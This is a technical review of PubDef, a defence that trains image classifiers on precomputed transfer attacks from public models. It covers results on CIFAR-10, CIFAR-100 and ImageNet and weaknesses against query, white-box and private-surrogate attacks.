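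In a test with PGD attacks from four public models, apparently on CIFAR-10, the measured payoffs would give the defender 73.0 percent accuracy if both sides played optimally. A single network trained on all four attacks did much better, with accuracies of 96.3, 90.4, 94.6 and 96.0 percent. One network can learn to handle several kinds of altered image, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack is coming. This is evidence against an ensemble that picks one specialist at random, but the comparison doesn't cover specialists that vote.

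PubDef therefore trains one network to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_{i=1}^{s\cdot a}\pi_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{adv},i}),y\big)\right]$$

where $x_{\text{adv},i}$ is the picture altered by attack $i$, and the weights $\pi_i$ add up to one. Unlike in ordinary adversarial training, the attacks don't depend on the current weights $\theta$, so the defender can compute them all once, before training starts. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 passes through the data cost as much as 26 passes of adversarial training, including the preparation.

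They tried several ways of weighting the attacks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew one attack at random for each training step. On ImageNet, that method gave 58.6 percent accuracy under the worst attack, compared with 62.3 percent when all attacks had equal weight and 63.0 percent when attacks with a higher loss got more weight. The paper gives both of the last two figures as its ImageNet result.

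### One public model of each training type

Training against every public model would be expensive, so the defender needs to choose a few. The way a public model had been trained mattered more than its architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues distinguish four types:

- standard training;
- adversarial training with a limit on the change to any single value;
- adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the change;
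- training for robustness to ordinary corruption, such as noise and blur.

The initial source models are the most robust model of each robust type and any standard model. The defence is then tested against attacks from all the public models, and a source model is replaced if attacks from another of its type do more damage. CIFAR-10 needed no replacements, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet needed one each. CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have only three source models because suitable public models trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean length were hard to find.

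Leaving out one type shows how much each contributes. These are accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Type left out of the training | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| Standard | 95.4 | 83.4 |
| Adversarial, limited per value | 95.3 | 80.6 |
| Adversarial, limited by Euclidean length | 95.0 | 60.1 |
| Corruption-robust | 94.9 | 56.9 |

The worst attack always came from the missing type. The pattern remained when another model replaced the missing one to keep the defence at four sources, although the loss for the corruption-robust type was noticeably smaller. Raising the number of sources from four to eight, 12 or 24 added only about one point under attack.

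The choice of model within each type also matters. When the researchers picked one model of each type at random, accuracy under the worst attack averaged 77.3 percent, 11 points below the chosen set's. When they picked models at random regardless of type, it averaged 62.9 percent.

### Results against 264 attacks

The main test, also used earlier on DVERGE and TRS, measures accuracy under the worst of 264 untargeted attacks (24 public models combined with 11 algorithms). Sitawarin and colleagues don't state the perturbation limits, but their comparison models come from RobustBench, so the limits are probably 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first without an attack and then under the worst one.

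| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 → 0.0 | 81.5 → 0.0 | 80.4 → 0.0 |
| Best adversarially trained network with the same architecture | 85.3 → 68.8 | 68.8 → 32.8 | 63.0 → 36.2 |
| PubDef | 96.1 → 88.6 | 76.2 → 50.8 | 78.6 → 63.0 |

PubDef's main appeal is that it keeps nearly all of the accuracy that adversarial training usually loses. On CIFAR-10, it made fewer errors under the most damaging attack than the adversarially trained network made with no attack.

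The comparison on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, probably exaggerates PubDef's advantage. The adversarially trained networks for both are also among the paper's 24 attack sources, so the worst attack on each network was probably a white-box attack on itself. The ImageNet figure of 36.2 percent fits this explanation, since it is close to the 35 percent that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from RobustBench kept against AutoAttack with full knowledge.

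This kind of attack is realistic against someone who deploys a downloaded model, but a defender could adversarially train a new network and keep it private. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, the better attacks from defended surrogates changed such networks' answers on about 12 percent of pictures at 4/255. If the attacks changed correct and wrong answers at the same rate, a private network that starts at 63 percent accuracy would keep about 55 percent, and PubDef's lead on ImageNet would shrink from 27 points to about eight. The CIFAR-10 baseline is not on the list of source models, so the 20-point gap there is better evidence. The ImageNet problem also weakens the earlier CIFAR-100 result, in which TRS beat the same baseline.

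PubDef trains only on PGD attacks from three or four public models, yet it resisted most other attacks. Its accuracy under the worst of the training attacks was 90.3 percent on CIFAR-10, 52.6 on CIFAR-100 and 70.6 on ImageNet. Extending the test to all 264 attacks lowered these figures by 1.7, 1.8 and 7.6 points. Most of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-100 therefore came from attacks the network had trained on. The designers had used attacks from the remaining public models to check their choice of source models, so those models were not entirely new to the defence.

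Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks occupy only a small part of the space of permitted perturbations. On three CIFAR-10 images, about 15 directions explained 90 percent of the variation among attacks from each of the two types of adversarially trained model. But each type supplied only 44 attacks, so 44 directions would have explained all the variation. Attacks from different standard models had an average cosine similarity of 0.04, so the idea doesn't explain why PubDef resists attacks from standard models it wasn't trained against.

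They also used the TRS penalty to try to make the private network's gradients differ from those of the public models. The resulting network had 49.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the worst attack, far lower than the accuracy from training on the attacks themselves.

### Would more surrogates break it?

An attacker could combine several public models. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four surrogates, with one model of each type in each group, and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each group. The best of these 33 attacks left PubDef with 91.7 percent accuracy, so it was weaker than the best single-surrogate attack, which left 88.6 percent.

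This disagrees with most of the evidence on surrogate ensembles. One possible reason is that averaging the logits of such different models produces a compromise that suits none of them. Another is that PubDef has trained on attacks from every type in the group. Neither explanation rules out a better ensemble attack, and the researchers left more elaborate ones for later work.

Ensemble adversarial training gives reason for caution here. Tramèr and colleagues had also found that combining surrogates did not strengthen the attack, but Yang and colleagues later used 20 surrogates to fool the same networks almost every time. PubDef may do better because its source models include defended ones, which the 2017 training did not use. Testing it against 20 or more surrogates, many of them defended, would show whether it does.

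*TransferBench* (Brau, 2025) provides some contrary evidence about ensemble attacks in general. It compared attacks that combine several surrogates with queries, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that included robust targets. The existing attacks did not generalise to the harder settings, and refining them with queries helped little or not at all.

### White-box and query attacks

An attacker with full knowledge of the network can reduce PubDef's accuracy to zero by running PGD for enough steps. A defender who puts the model on users' devices therefore can't rely on PubDef, since somebody may extract the weights.

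Attacks that query the target are almost as dangerous. Sitawarin and colleagues ran the Square attack, which uses the target's scores, with up to 1,000 queries per image. They repeated the test with an existing defence that adds random noise to each query. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent, first without an attack and then after 1,000 queries. The noise levels are standard deviations for pixel values between 0 and 1.

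| Network | No noise | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.3 → 0.2 | 92.0 → 53.2 | 89.2 → 66.2 |
| Adversarial training | 85.3 → 67.3 | 85.2 → 76.5 | 85.0 → 78.9 |
| PubDef | 96.1 → 8.8 | 92.6 → 75.6 | 88.9 → 79.8 |

Without noise, PubDef was only 8.6 points better than no defence. With noise, it did about as well as adversarial training, one point worse at the lower noise level and one point better at the higher. But the higher level also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unattacked images by seven points, which reduced its lead over adversarial training on those images from 11 points to four.

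The noise provides much of the protection in these tests, but an attacker can reduce its effect by submitting the same picture several times and averaging the scores. Averaging four scores halves the random variation. The defender must also detect or limit repeated queries.

Hiding the scores helps more. With only the predicted label and 1,000 queries, the HopSkipJump attack needed an average change of about 12/255 to fool PubDef on CIFAR-10, compared with 7/255 for the undefended network and 39/255 for the adversarially trained one.

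### An attacker who trains a private surrogate

Sitawarin and colleagues say that private surrogates might get around PubDef but do not test them. The assumption that an attacker can't train a model is the weakest part of their argument. Data for common tasks are public, fine-tuning a downloaded model takes modest resources, and an attacker who can make enough queries can use the target model to label training images, as in *Beware the Black-Box*.

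The most obvious attack on PubDef is to build a copy of it, since the recipe, the code and the models that supply its training attacks are all public. An attacker could train several copies on similar data and attack them together. Adversarial examples for the copies would be easy to find because PubDef has no white-box robustness. We don't know whether these examples would transfer to the target, but SHIELD lost two thirds of its correct answers to an attacker who did much the same.

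Using several private copies might help the defender only if the copies have different remaining weaknesses. PubDef's training doesn't encourage such differences, since every copy trains against attacks on the same few public models. Testing whether attacks transfer between independently trained PubDef networks would take little compute, and a defender would learn more from it than from adding public models to the 24.

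### Public models released later

PubDef's own experiments suggest that if training already included a newly published model's type, attacks made on that model may reduce accuracy only slightly, as attacks on most of the other public models did. The results with randomly chosen sources are less reassuring, because the designers selected their final sources after seeing how damaging all the public models were, which a defender can't do with a model that doesn't exist yet.

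A new type of model would be a more serious problem. Leaving corruption-robust models out of training led to a 32-point loss on CIFAR-10, even though the defence was trained on three other types. A defender who deployed it before the first corruption-robust model was released would have had the same loss after the release.

Recent work suggests where new types could come from. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) changed either a defended system's purifier, which cleans the picture, or its visual encoder, while keeping the other fixed. Attacks transferred well between components with similar robust behaviour, but poorly from ordinary CLIP encoders to robust ones and from weak purifiers to stronger ones. PubDef's 24 sources for each dataset include no diffusion purifiers or robust CLIP encoders. The study did not test these attacks on PubDef. PubDef learns from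 fixed attacks and may not share the weaknesses of the defences studied.

A published PubDef network would be a new type of public model too. Publishing it would give attackers the surrogate they would otherwise have to train, much as the release of the 2017 network did.

The defender can respond by adding each new type of model to those it trains against. Starting with the most robust model may not find the best example of that type, since Fenaux and colleagues found little connection between a defended model's robustness and its value as a surrogate. The defender would still have to test several. Some later defences don't need a list of public models. In *Defending Against Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks Using SVD-Driven Feature Evolution*, Liu (2025) breaks down the network's internal features, suppresses those that contribute most to an attack, and reports the best results so far against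 transfer attacks. Each retraining of PubDef may take less computation than adversarial training, but the attacker can use a new model on the day it appears, while the defender needs time to notice it, compute the attacks and train again.
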